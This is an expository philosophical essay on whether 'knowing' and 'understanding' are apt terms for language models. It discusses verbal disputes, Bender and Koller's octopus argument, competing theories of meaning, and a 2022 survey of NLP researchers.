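# Whether "knowing" and "understanding" are useful terms for describing what language models do

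## What is being asked, and how to tell a dispute about words from one about facts

People who build, study or use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often describe them in words from ordinary psychology. They say that a model knows the capital of France, or that it does not really understand a question it has just answered. A statement that credits a system with a mental state, or denies it one, is an ascription. Researchers disagree about whether ascriptions of knowledge and understanding to language models are ever true, and about whether the question deserves an answer. Some suspect that it concerns only the use of two English words.

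A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how it works. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a list of numbers, which successive layers of the network adjust based on the earlier text. If "baseball" has already appeared, for example, the numbers for "bat" may lose their connection with animals. The last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. Training on huge quantities of text adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of instructions and good responses, and on human ratings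 of its answers. They also train "reasoning" models to write out intermediate steps before answering.

None of this reveals what procedure the finished network carries out. Keller and Eisenmann point out that engineers know the hardware, the arithmetic and the training objective exactly, but still can't predict from them much of what the models turn out to do. So researchers look at the network's internal activity, the numbers that pass through it as it processes a text. A feature is a direction in that activity that stands for some property or thing, such as being in French. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a procedure. To test whether the activity contains some piece of information, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activity as its input. If the probe can tell French sentences from English ones that were not in its training data,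 the activity contains that information. But the network may not use it. To check, the researcher needs an intervention, which means changing the activity and seeing whether the output changes as predicted. If strengthening the supposed French direction turns an English reply into a French one, the direction affects which language the network replies in.

### What "know" and "understand" ordinarily demand

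Most of the argument about "know" concerns propositional knowledge, or knowing *that* something is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives the traditional analysis, which has three conditions. What a person knows must be true, so nobody knows that Hillary Clinton won the 2016 American election, however sure they were beforehand. The person must also believe it outright, not just think it likely. And the belief must be justified, so someone who feels certain, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does. Most philosophers think all three conditions are necessary but doubt that they are sufficient. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara gave a counterexample in the eighth century, in which thirsty travellers mistake a mirage for water, walk to the spot, and find water there under a rock. They had good reason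 to believe there was water there, but their belief was true only by luck. No repaired analysis has won wide acceptance.

Everyday use is often looser. A teacher who asks how many pupils know that Vienna is the capital of Austria wants the number who answer "Vienna", and does not care how they learned it. Some epistemologists conclude that "know" has a second, lightweight sense that requires only true belief. The philosopher Colin Radford imagined a case in which even belief seems to be missing. Albert thinks he is guessing in a history quiz, yet he gets most of the answers right, including 1603 for the death of Elizabeth I. Radford held that Albert knows the date without believing it, and there is evidence that many ordinary speakers agree. The choice of sense makes a large difference for language models. A model that answers "Vienna" knows the capital by the teacher's standard, but the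 full analysis also requires belief. In *Machine understanding*, a review of what "understand" could mean for current AI systems, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) note that whether such systems have beliefs is controversial.

Knowing *how* to do something, such as ride a bicycle, may be different from knowing facts. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that the first does not reduce to the second, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, this has been the received view among philosophers since. Someone who accepts it can say that a model knows how to translate Finnish without deciding whether it knows any facts.

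"Understand" is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) calls it "a protean concept", and philosophers do not even agree on whether it is a kind of knowledge. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argued that it is, against nearly every major epistemologist who had considered the question. A common starting point, which Chen and colleagues take from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, is that to understand something is "to see how things hang together". "See" is a metaphor, and philosophers disagreed about what it means for human beings before anyone asked about machines. James Woodward ties it to the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Others think it requires conscious imagination. For example, a person who accepts that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth may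 still gain something from seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn.

Understanding also comes in degrees, since a person can see more or fewer of the connections. Baumberger's definition in *Explicating Objectual Understanding* (2019) allows for degrees but has one fixed requirement, a sufficient commitment to some theory of the subject. Two people can therefore agree about how much of a subject a model handles, and which parts, but disagree about whether it understands the subject, because they differ on how much is enough to count as understanding.

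### Barring the word

Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute arises wholly because of that disagreement. The standard example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. Whether he goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means passing from the squirrel's north to its east, south and west, but not if it means being first in front of the squirrel, then at its right side, then behind it. Everyone in the quarrel agrees about where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so if they also agreed about the meaning, they would have nothing left to argue about.

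A dispute about whether language models understand can be partly about words and partly about facts. The mix also depends on who is arguing. Two people may disagree over the sentence "language models understand" because they mean different things by "understand", while another two mean the same thing and disagree about what the models do. So nobody can declare the question verbal once and for all, because the answer depends on what particular people are disagreeing about.

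In Chalmers's test, which he calls the method of elimination, the parties stop using the contested word and its obvious synonyms. They then look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, and whose truth or falsity would help settle the original question. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about the facts. If they find none, it was verbal, with an exception I discuss below. People who disagree over whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer will still disagree, without the word "murderer", over whether he used a knife on his ex-wife. But the dispute over whether Pluto is a planet leaves very little to disagree about once "planet" is removed. The test does not require a definition, but when the parties have rival ones, Chalmers suggests giving each its own label. For example, one person may use "freedom" to mean the ability to do what one wants (freedom-1),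 and another to mean the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices (freedom-2). If they do not disagree about anything involving freedom-1 or freedom-2, their dispute about freedom was verbal.

Yudkowsky's *Taboo Your Words* (2008) recommends much the same exercise and shows that barring a word can uncover a disagreement as well as dissolve one. In one example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it doesn't. Without the word "sound", Albert would say that the fall generates acoustic vibrations and Barry that it generates no auditory experience, and both can be right. In another, Albert expects Socrates to die after drinking hemlock and Barry expects him to survive, but they may not notice that they disagree if both keep calling Socrates "human". Yudkowsky is stricter than Chalmers in that he advises against defining the word at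 all or inventing a new one to replace it. He wants the speaker to describe what an observer would see and what mechanism is at work, so replacing "understands" with "has a genuine grasp of" doesn't help.

A replacement can also leave out what one party cared about. In one thought experiment, a computer predicts everything a woman does, using calculations so unlike her thinking that no experience accompanies them. Anyone who replaces "has experiences" with a description of behaviour must say that the simulated woman has experiences. A critic could fairly object that the description leaves out experience itself, and could be right without having a better description to offer. Chalmers allows for such cases. Two people could agree about everything else in a mouse and still have a factual disagreement about whether it is conscious, because "conscious" may be so basic that they can't state the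 disagreement in more basic terms. He calls such disputes bedrock, and thinks that speakers can only rarely claim to have reached one.

The word "understand" seems replaceable. Someone who denies that a model understands because it experiences nothing can just say that it experiences nothing. Some writers nonetheless argue that nobody can do without the word.

In July 2023 a contributor to the online forum LessWrong turned the suspicion on language models directly, in a post with the title *Whether LLMs “understand” anything is mostly a terminological dispute* ("LLM" is short for large language model). The contributor, who admitted to speculating about what other people mean, found four claims under the one word:

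- The model's weights encode an algorithmic representation of the thing in question.
- The weights encode a much more general reasoning ability, one that can model many abstractions with no obvious relation to each other, including the one in question.
- The model has that general ability, together with some distinction between map and territory, that is, between a representation and what it represents.
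- The model has that general ability in a form that resembles human "system 2" thinking, the laborious explicit reasoning that people sometimes do when other options are not good enough.

The contributor thought it obvious that weights encode representations of particular things, and pointed to work on modular arithmetic, mazes and the board game Othello. The contributor was more cautious about general reasoning ("I wouldn't bet against" it), and thought that models did not yet have the map–territory distinction or laborious reasoning. In the contributor's view, evidence could in principle settle such arguments once people had cleared up confusions of language, but most of the arguments "probably aren't worth the time".

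The list supports the title less than it might seem to. Removing the word "understand" still leaves four claims about networks that people can dispute. One reader objected that a sense of map and territory comes by degrees and had already begun to emerge, and that techniques that make a model explore and check several lines of reasoning already emulated laborious reasoning. In Chalmers's terms, the dispute is at most partly verbal. The verdict on laborious reasoning is also less secure now, because developers train models to produce a sequence of reasoning steps before they respond. Keller and Eisenmann report that this improves performance on tasks involving logic. People can argue about whether it resembles human deliberation closely enough, but a change in training methods could not have cast doubt on a purely verbal claim. Whether the arguments are worth having depends on what their outcome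 would affect, and the post gives no examples either way.

### Two systems that predict how far things fall

Chen and colleagues have an example in which the parties agree on every fact from the outset. Two systems take a number of seconds and return the distance that an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP contains a table with a finite set of observations: how far an object fell in one second, in two seconds, and so on. EQUATION computes the distance from a formula,

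d = ½ × g × t²

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. On a particular test LOOK-UP gives the correct answer for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%. The formula can do worse on times that the table covers because it describes an idealised fall, without air friction.

Two imaginary scientists consider the results. Dr Benchmark thinks that test performance is at least part of understanding, and concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Decode thinks the score is only indirect evidence of understanding. She credits EQUATION with the deeper understanding because its internal structure captures something about the process that generated the data, which the table contains at best implicitly.

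If the word "understanding" is barred, both scientists still accept the two scores and agree that one system contains a table and the other a formula. They also make the same predictions. When asked about 2.5 seconds, a time missing from the table, EQUATION will return about 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP will fail. If understanding-1 is a high score on this test and understanding-2 is an internal structure that captures the process, they agree that LOOK-UP has more understanding-1 and EQUATION has more understanding-2. Their dispute, as it stands, is therefore verbal. An engineer can still choose between the systems without using the word. One who will only ever ask about the tabulated times, in air, has reason to use the table, and one who needs any other time has to use the formula.

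Chen and colleagues conclude instead that the scientists need an account of understanding. They find two core accounts in philosophy and in the practice of AI research. On the ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do. This view draws partly on Wittgenstein's idea that meaning is use, so that a person understands "bottle" if she can use the word appropriately in different contexts, whatever is in her head. Dr Benchmark's version is crude because he looks at a single score. Researchers who build benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) mostly want to learn about a wider ability, so they test for generalisation, which is success on cases unlike those in the training data. An ability theorist who tries a time missing from the table will agree with Dr Decode about EQUATION, without needing to look inside either system.

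On this account, it is hard to infer the ability from observed performance. EQUATION predicts falls in a vacuum well, but this doesn't show whether it understands falling objects in general or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Performance can also mislead, because even the best models overfit popular benchmarks and struggle when the test data shift slightly. A score also becomes poor evidence once developers optimise a system for it.

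On a model-based account, understanding is a matter of what a system has inside, such as representations or algorithms. Often the proposed component is a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world and guides the system's output. EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time and LOOK-UP does not, even over a range of cases where the two give identical answers. On this account, a model that includes Newton's laws of motion is also deeper than one that includes only Kepler's laws of planetary motion, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's.

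A model theorist still has to say which internal properties count and how to find them. Probes and similar methods work under limited conditions, and Chen and colleagues warn that they can be unreliable. EQUATION's formula is also, strictly, false of objects that fall through air. Philosophers disagree about whether a false idealisation, such as the frictionless plane, can itself be part of understanding or whether any help it gives comes from something else. Having the right representation may also not be enough. If a student's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation but she kept misapplying it, most people would hesitate to say that she understood it. A model theorist can answer by requiring the representation to guide behaviour, but then understanding again depends partly on ability.

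### Where it came from, and what it is like

Either account can take on extra requirements, such as one about causal history. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, over many conversations. It has never met a second woman, Alex B., who is so similar that conversations with her would have left the system in exactly the same state. Anyone who feels that the system understands Alex but not Alex B. cares about how it acquired its representations, since its present abilities and workings don't distinguish the two women. The same requirement complicates the comparison of LOOK-UP and EQUATION. If LOOK-UP's table contains real measurements, it has a direct connection with particular falls on Earth, including the effects of air friction, but that would hardly mean it understands gravity. The example includes no history for EQUATION, and people who judge the pair differently may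 be guessing at different histories.

The other requirement is experience. The philosopher Stephen Turner gives the example of a mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The mother means that the girl has not experienced love, not that she misunderstands the word. Experience does not distinguish a table from a formula, but it may partly explain the appeal of the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. There is also no widely accepted way to measure experience. Chen and colleagues suspect that when experience matters, it matters as a cause. Perhaps only someone who has felt love can form an adequate representation of it, in which case the understanding would lie in the representation.

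### Evidence, and the thing it is evidence for

The two scientists disagree most sharply about whether performance constitutes understanding or is evidence for something else. Finding a table inside the system could overturn the claim that it understands if performance is evidence, but nothing found inside could do so if performance constitutes understanding. Chen and colleagues illustrate the point with the bar exam, which law graduates take to get a licence to practise. A high score is good evidence about a graduate because people who score well usually also have relevant knowledge and some experience, and can cope with new cases. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored within the top 10%. It had no experience of legal practice, and it may have lacked the ability to generalise that the exam picks out in people. Anyone who trusts the model because of its score is relying on the assumptions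 that make the score informative about a graduate, and these may not hold for the model.

The same paper then describes four hypothetical scientists who disagree over whether an AI system understands anxiety. Dr M has decoded internal representations that correspond to the key features of anxiety. Dr A has excellent benchmark results, Dr E has the history of the system's training and interactions with the world, and Dr P has an account of whether the system experiences anything like anxiety. Unless they say what they mean by "understanding", they will talk past one another. This time the dispute could affect a decision, because whether it is acceptable to deploy the system as a therapist, or to let it prescribe medication, could depend on what the people responsible think it understands.

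Chen and colleagues expect that agreement about what constitutes understanding would help those people. It might, but a regulator could settle much of what she needs to know without it. She could ask whether the system's advice holds up for unusual patients, and whether patients still value its sympathy once they realise that it is artificial, and base her decision on the answers. Chalmers points out that if a law or a contract contains the word, somebody has to settle what it covers, so the dispute has consequences even if it is only verbal. Disputes over words that convey strong approval or blame also have consequences. His example is "torture", and "understands" would convey some approval on the label of a medical product.

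### Which system, and what it is supposed to understand

A good deal of confusion arises simply because "Does it understand?" doesn't specify which system is meant or what it is supposed to understand. Chen and colleagues ask speakers to specify both: does system S understand target T? S may be a whole class of systems, such as language models in general, or one trained model in a fixed version. It may also be that model with access to the internet, or with a person who prompts it to work step by step. It may even be the model and the person as a unit, just as one might ask whether the scientific community understands consciousness. A model that fails a logic problem alone may solve it with prompting, and the failure and the success are then facts about different systems. S is harder to identify in commercial products, because many of them pass a query to one of several models under a single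 name, and an outside researcher may not be able to tell which one she has tested.

The target needs to be specified just as carefully, because "language" can mean the meanings of words, English syntax, or several other things, and a system may handle one but not another. There is a fair case that LOOK-UP understands the distances that objects fell in the listed times, but almost none that it understands gravity. Someone who tests one model on English syntax and concludes that language models understand language has generalized too far about both the system and the target. Chen and colleagues propose stating S and T, the account of understanding, and any extra requirement, then narrowing the claim until it matches the evidence.

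This procedure keeps the word and makes the speaker spell out what it stands for, whereas Chalmers and Yudkowsky take the word away. In practice the two routes demand nearly the same information, and they lead to three questions about any case in which someone says that a language model knows or understands something, or denies it:

1. What did the speaker claim with the word?
2. Would the parties still disagree once they restated the claim without it?
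3. Which prediction or decision depended on the answer?

The second and third can give different results. Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode no longer disagree once they drop the word "understand", but if a safety rule allowed only systems that "understand" falling objects, whoever applied it would have to choose one doctor's use of the word over the other's.

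## The octopus argument: can a system trained only on text understand it?

The argument over language models grew out of an older one about computers. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with rule books. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the characters, copies out what the rules prescribe, and passes back answers that Chinese speakers find sensible. He understands neither the questions nor the answers, and Searle concluded that following rules for handling symbols is not enough for understanding. In what philosophers call the systems reply, critics objected that the man is only one part of the system, and that if anything understands Chinese, it is the man, the books and his notes together. Searle answered that the man could memorise the books and do all the work in his head, and that he would then contain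 the whole system but still not know what any character meant.

Both sides accept that the room's answers are good, so no question in Chinese, however hard, could settle the matter. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), told a similar story about language models. They argued more boldly that the answers of a system trained only on text would eventually show that it lacked understanding, whereas Searle had assumed that the room could answer perfectly.

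### Form, meaning and an undersea cable

Their argument depends on its definitions. Form is any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, the bytes of a text file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains each pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use e to evoke i. A communicative intent is what the speaker wants to convey or bring about. Someone who calls "Open the window!" wants the listener to open a particular window. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent from it.

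Bender and Koller distinguish this from conventional meaning, which stays the same in every context. A listener needs more than conventional meaning to understand a speaker. If a photographer asks somebody to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that the name stands for a pose with one hand inside the coat. But conventional meaning also relates language to something outside it, since it must be possible to test a sentence for truth against some model of the world.

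With these definitions, the argument has four steps:

1. To understand an expression is to recover the communicative intent behind it.
2. Communicative intents concern things outside language.
3. A language model's training data contain expressions, but neither the intents nor the things.
4. So the data do not contain enough information for the model to learn how expressions relate to intents, or to conventional meanings.

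The octopus illustrates the third and fourth steps. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and in time learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. While A only wants to chat about her day, the octopus may fool her, because small talk mainly has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one, and asks how his turned out. The octopus does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. It may notice that they occur in the same contexts as "nails" and "mangos", and reply "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to. A may well accept this, but Bender and Koller say that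 she alone is then giving the reply its meaning. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. The octopus has nothing useful to say, because it would need to connect words with objects to answer her.

Bender and Koller give two further examples in which the task requires no ingenuity. In the first, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never sees a program's inputs and outputs. It is then asked to run a program. In the second, a model trains on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that both tests are ridiculous, and say that this is the point, because the training data lack what the tests require. They also reject the idea that children learn a language just by hearing it. Dutch children who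 choose to watch German television do not pick up German from it, and infants in one experiment learned Mandarin sound distinctions from a person in the room but not from a screen. These findings are good evidence about children, but weaker evidence about a system that takes in vastly more text than any child hears.

Bender and Koller also tried the bear example on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. It answered the plain cry for help with "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a prompt in which a man called Robinson asks a survivalist for advice, and collected five continuations. One told Robinson to punch the bear, run to the store, and later give her all the sticks. In another, the survivalist offered only "#YouCanDoIt", and the text then became a news report about a small grizzly. They also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It gave seven, six,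 ten and five, and once no number. They concluded that GPT-2 had learned which words go with bears and sticks but did not know what the words meant, and they argued that no model trained purely on text could do such sums. Ten continuations from one early model are weak evidence for these conclusions, since it may have failed simply because it was small.

### Does later success count against the argument?

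Today's chatbots do not fail like this. They complete the sum with "eight", and their advice to someone with two sticks facing a bear is at least about that situation. Even *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) calls it unquestionable that chatbots are highly proficient at producing fluent and informative text.

Whether this refutes Bender and Koller depends on how much of their argument was a prediction. They did predict that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, reads them as claiming that more complicated questions would necessarily reveal how shallow the octopus's understanding was. On that reading, correct sums and sensible advice are evidence against them.

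Bender and Koller can fairly reply that their claim was about systems trained only to predict text, which is what they meant by "language model". Developers now also train chatbots on example instructions and human ratings, as the previous section described, and Bender and Koller allowed from the start that extra signals could teach a system something about meaning. Even the code on GitHub contains such signals, because programmers write unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs. A chatbot that answers "eight" therefore does not refute their claim, but read this way, the claim no longer covers most of the systems people use.

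The phrase "sufficiently sensitive" also lets a critic dismiss any test the model passes as not sensitive enough, and sometimes the critic is right. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe how BERT, a Google model, did nearly as well as people on a test of argument comprehension. One item gave the argument that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The model had to pick the statement consistent with this argument, either that grand theft auto is a felony or that it isn't. Researchers then discovered that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer, and when they altered the items to remove this cue, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that very large models exploit correlations too subtle for people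 to notice, and that any test may contain some. But they also ask whether it would still make sense to call these correlations spurious if they gave a model abilities equivalent to human understanding. A shortcut is a reason to distrust a score because it fails in some cases, so a critic should be able to identify those cases.

Bender and Koller's answer to people who think more data would be enough looks weaker now. They argued that because people constantly say new things, an octopus that did not learn meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That is true of a system that works like LOOK-UP, the table of falling times in the previous section, but EQUATION used a rule to handle times that nobody had listed. Whether a network trained on text ends up with something more like a table or more like a rule depends on the network, and their definitions don't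 settle it.

Other readers think the argument does not depend on behaviour. According to *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023), systems that handle only form lack understanding "by definition" on Bender and Koller's account. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) finds the proof convincing under some mainstream definitions of "meaning" but not others, and criticises later papers for citing it as though it had exposed a particular defect in recent models. If meaning is a relation to something outside language, and a system deals only with language, then the system lacks understanding regardless of how it performs on tests.

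Bender and Koller seem to want both the prediction and the definition, but their discussion of translation shows a tension between the two. Some translation systems learn from separate texts in two languages, without translated pairs. Bender and Koller write that if these systems became as accurate as those that learn from pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they then suggest that it might only show that accurate translation does not require understanding. Someone can consistently hold that view, but it implies that the accuracy of translations was never evidence about understanding.

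### Meaning from relations, reference from other people

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the definition. They argue that a word's meaning lies largely in its conceptual role, which is how the concept behind it relates to other concepts. They ask the reader to imagine postage stamps that are made of clear glass, too small to see, larger than a house, or only online. These stamps share a connection with letters, payment and delivery rather than any feature a person could point at, and much of that connection can be learned from text. On this view, a model that assigns a high probability to people putting stamps on letters to have them delivered has acquired part of the concept. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as examples of concepts that have no direct basis in perception even for people.

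*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that even in simple models the positions of words correlate significantly with human ratings of how concepts relate. Bender and Koller had already accepted that networks capture similarity of meaning, but called it "only a weak reflection of actual meaning". Both sides therefore accept the correlation but disagree about what to call it. A conceptual role traditionally also includes inferences, however, and both sides can test whether a model makes these reliably. For example, someone who has the concept of a stamp can work out what may happen to a letter without one.

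Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, keep the requirement that words connect with the world but deny that each speaker has to make the connection personally. Suppose Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until she reads, on an unreliable web page, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact Kurt Gödel did. When Lucy repeats the claim she says something false, but she says it about Peano, although she has never met him and her only belief about him is wrong. Her word refers to him because she got it from people who used it for him. The text that a language model trains on has the same kind of history, so the model's "Peano" may refer to Peano too. (This makes causal history count in the model's favour, whereas in the previous section it was an extra requirement to meet.)

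If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the octopus's messages about coconuts may well refer to coconuts, but that alone would not amount to understanding. Lucy refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, and the octopus could likewise refer to rope without being able to help A build anything.

### Parrots and next tokens

The sceptical view has spread well beyond philosophy through two slogans. One is that language models only predict the next token. The other is that they are "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The phrase suggests that a model mimics language without understanding it and picks its words partly by chance. Gomes and Shyam (2024) argue in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* that neither slogan establishes any fundamental limit on what a model can do.

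They point out that next-token prediction is how the model learns, and compare it with a method for checking whether a string belongs to a language. For example, a tiny language might have two sentences, "dogs bark" and "dogs sleep". Removing "dogs" from the front leaves "bark" and "sleep", a set called the derivative of the language with respect to "dogs". Removing "bark" from the front of what remains leaves a set containing the empty string, which proves that "dogs bark" belongs to the language. "Dogs fly" would fail at the last step. The check also works from the right-hand end, where it resembles training, because the model receives a beginning and has to predict the token that completes it to a string in the language. So the model learns which strings belong to the language, which implies nothing about what it can then use the language for.

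This works as a reply to the slogan, but it doesn't answer Bender and Koller, because by form they mean the set of strings that belong to a language. Gomes and Shyam therefore need a separate reply to the octopus argument, and they ask about knowledge instead of meaning. They take knowledge to be justified true belief, and they say a model believes that Hillary Clinton didn't win the 2016 election if it denies under repeated questioning that she did. They also adopt the philosopher Alexander Bird's idea that evidence need not come from the senses. Kepler inferred the laws of planetary motion from Tycho Brahe's observations, and Newton then used Kepler's laws as evidence for his law of force. A person can know that lead melts at 327.5 °C long after forgetting where she read it, and nobody perceives quarks directly. So if the islanders reported enough about their surroundings, the octopus "just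 might know what is up".

The comparison with quarks is good because it undermines the idea that knowing about a thing requires contact with it. Gomes and Shyam are less persuasive about what AI systems do know than about what an octopus could know. They argue that information from AI systems is itself knowledge because it has served as evidence for new human knowledge about chess and protein folding. But a thermometer also supplies evidence, and the people who read it have the knowledge. Whether a model is more like a thermometer or more like Kepler depends on whether it has beliefs, and Gomes and Shyam largely settle that by stipulating a relaxed notion of belief. They also concede that a language model does not know how to ride a bicycle.

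### The case that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the sceptical side, arguing that what language models produce has no meaning. They hold that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

To support the first premise, they describe a case in which they think most people would judge that the speaker said something false. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in the window, mistakes it for the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally assumes she means that. If she did say something false, her intention fixed what "bat" meant, even though a better interpretation was available. The point also applies to unambiguous words, because marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves. Any set of them could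 belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to connect her words with the conventions of one language.

These intentions need not be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and her implicit intention is the fact that the first concept explains why she spoke. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think a language model has nothing comparable. Tokens often do not match units of meaning, and training rewards only token prediction. The same kind of network can process protein sequences or brain scans, and it cannot detect that its numbers stand for words. The model also assigns the letters b-a-t the same list of numbers whichever bat the text is about.

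The last of these reasons is a factual claim, and it is true only where text enters the network. Later layers adjust the numbers to fit the context, as with "bat" after "baseball" in the previous section. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of a chatbot that answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about bats, and argue that nothing determines what "bat" means there. Yet their own account of implicit intention refers to internal representations that explain what a speaker says. Researchers could use probes and interventions to look for a difference inside the model between the two meanings of "bat". If they found one, Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that the numbers, like the letters, can be interpreted in infinitely many ways. But someone could say the same of the activity in Sita's brain, so they would need to explain what determines its interpretation.

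One reply to Piantadosi and Hill uses the word "and" as an example. On a conceptual-role view, a word means *and* if its user infers "A and B" from A and B together, and infers either one from "A and B". An electrical component called an AND gate follows the same pattern with high and low voltages, but it doesn't mean anything. So following the pattern is not enough for meaning unless A and B already express something that can be true or false. This argument works for a single connective, but a model's words stand in a far larger web of relations. That web fits far fewer subjects than the AND gate's pattern does, though perhaps still more than one.

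They quote Saul Kripke, one of the founders of the theory that reference depends on a word's history, against Mandelkern and Linzen. Kripke held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it as others did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides it would be a nice name for his pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated this objection and argued that any such intention must be very slight, since many speakers couldn't describe it. They saw no clear argument that models can or can't have it.

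Hattiangadi and Schoubye say the outputs still seem meaningful because people attribute an "ersatz meaning" to them, as they would if an ant crawling in the sand happened to leave a trail that looked like an English sentence. They accept that people acquire true beliefs, and even knowledge, by reading chatbot output in this way. The ant comparison leaves out how often this happens. If an ant's trails correctly answered a thousand questions, any explanation would have to include something about the ant.

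### The 2022 survey

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP) in May and June 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* They asked whether respondents agreed with the statement "Some generative model trained only on text, given enough data and computational resources ..." Of those who took a side, 51% agreed or weakly agreed. Mitchell and Krakauer attribute this figure to all 480 people who completed the survey, but it covers only the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Those 327 were about 5% of the researchers who qualified, and the United States was overrepresented.

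To agree with the statement, respondents only had to think that some model, given enough data, could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Even someone who thought that GPT-2 understood nothing could agree. Disagreeing meant ruling out every possible model and every non-trivial sense of the word. Surprisingly, nearly half of those who took a side disagreed. The most likely explanation is that many of them had a definition like Bender and Koller's in mind. Michael and colleagues deliberately gave no definition and told respondents to answer according to how they thought the community *should* use "understand", so the question was partly about how the word should be used. Many respondents complained that this made it harder to answer, although only 3–5% called any of the questions in that part of the survey ill-posed.

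Other results suggest the same mixture. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also have access to images or other data, as one would expect if many respondents thought meaning requires a link to things outside text. Only 36% thought text-only tests could in principle measure how well a model understands, so some respondents must believe that a model could understand but that no such test could show how well. For them, understanding must involve more than performance in text. In the United States, 61% agreed with the original statement, compared with 31% in Europe. Researchers in both places read the same papers, so part of the gap may come from using the word "understand" differently.

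The answers were also related to expectations about what systems will do. People who agreed were more likely to think that recent work had brought artificial general intelligence closer (a correlation of 0.42) and that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field (0.30). The correlations are moderate, and Michael and colleagues warn that some answers may have signalled loyalty to a camp. A survey could separate these expectations from views about the word by asking whether a model trained only on text will pass some specified new test.

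### The dispute without "meaning" and "understand"

Chalmers's numbered labels can separate three senses of "meaning". Meaning-1 is a link between an expression and the intent of whoever produced it, meaning-2 is a concept's role among other concepts, and meaning-3 is a reference that a word has because of its history. Bender and Koller claim that text alone can't teach a system meaning-1, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim that chatbot output lacks it. Piantadosi and Hill claim that models have some meaning-2, and Mandelkern and Linzen claim that models' words may have meaning-3. All four claims can be true at once. If the dispute is only about which of the three senses should be called "meaning", it is verbal.

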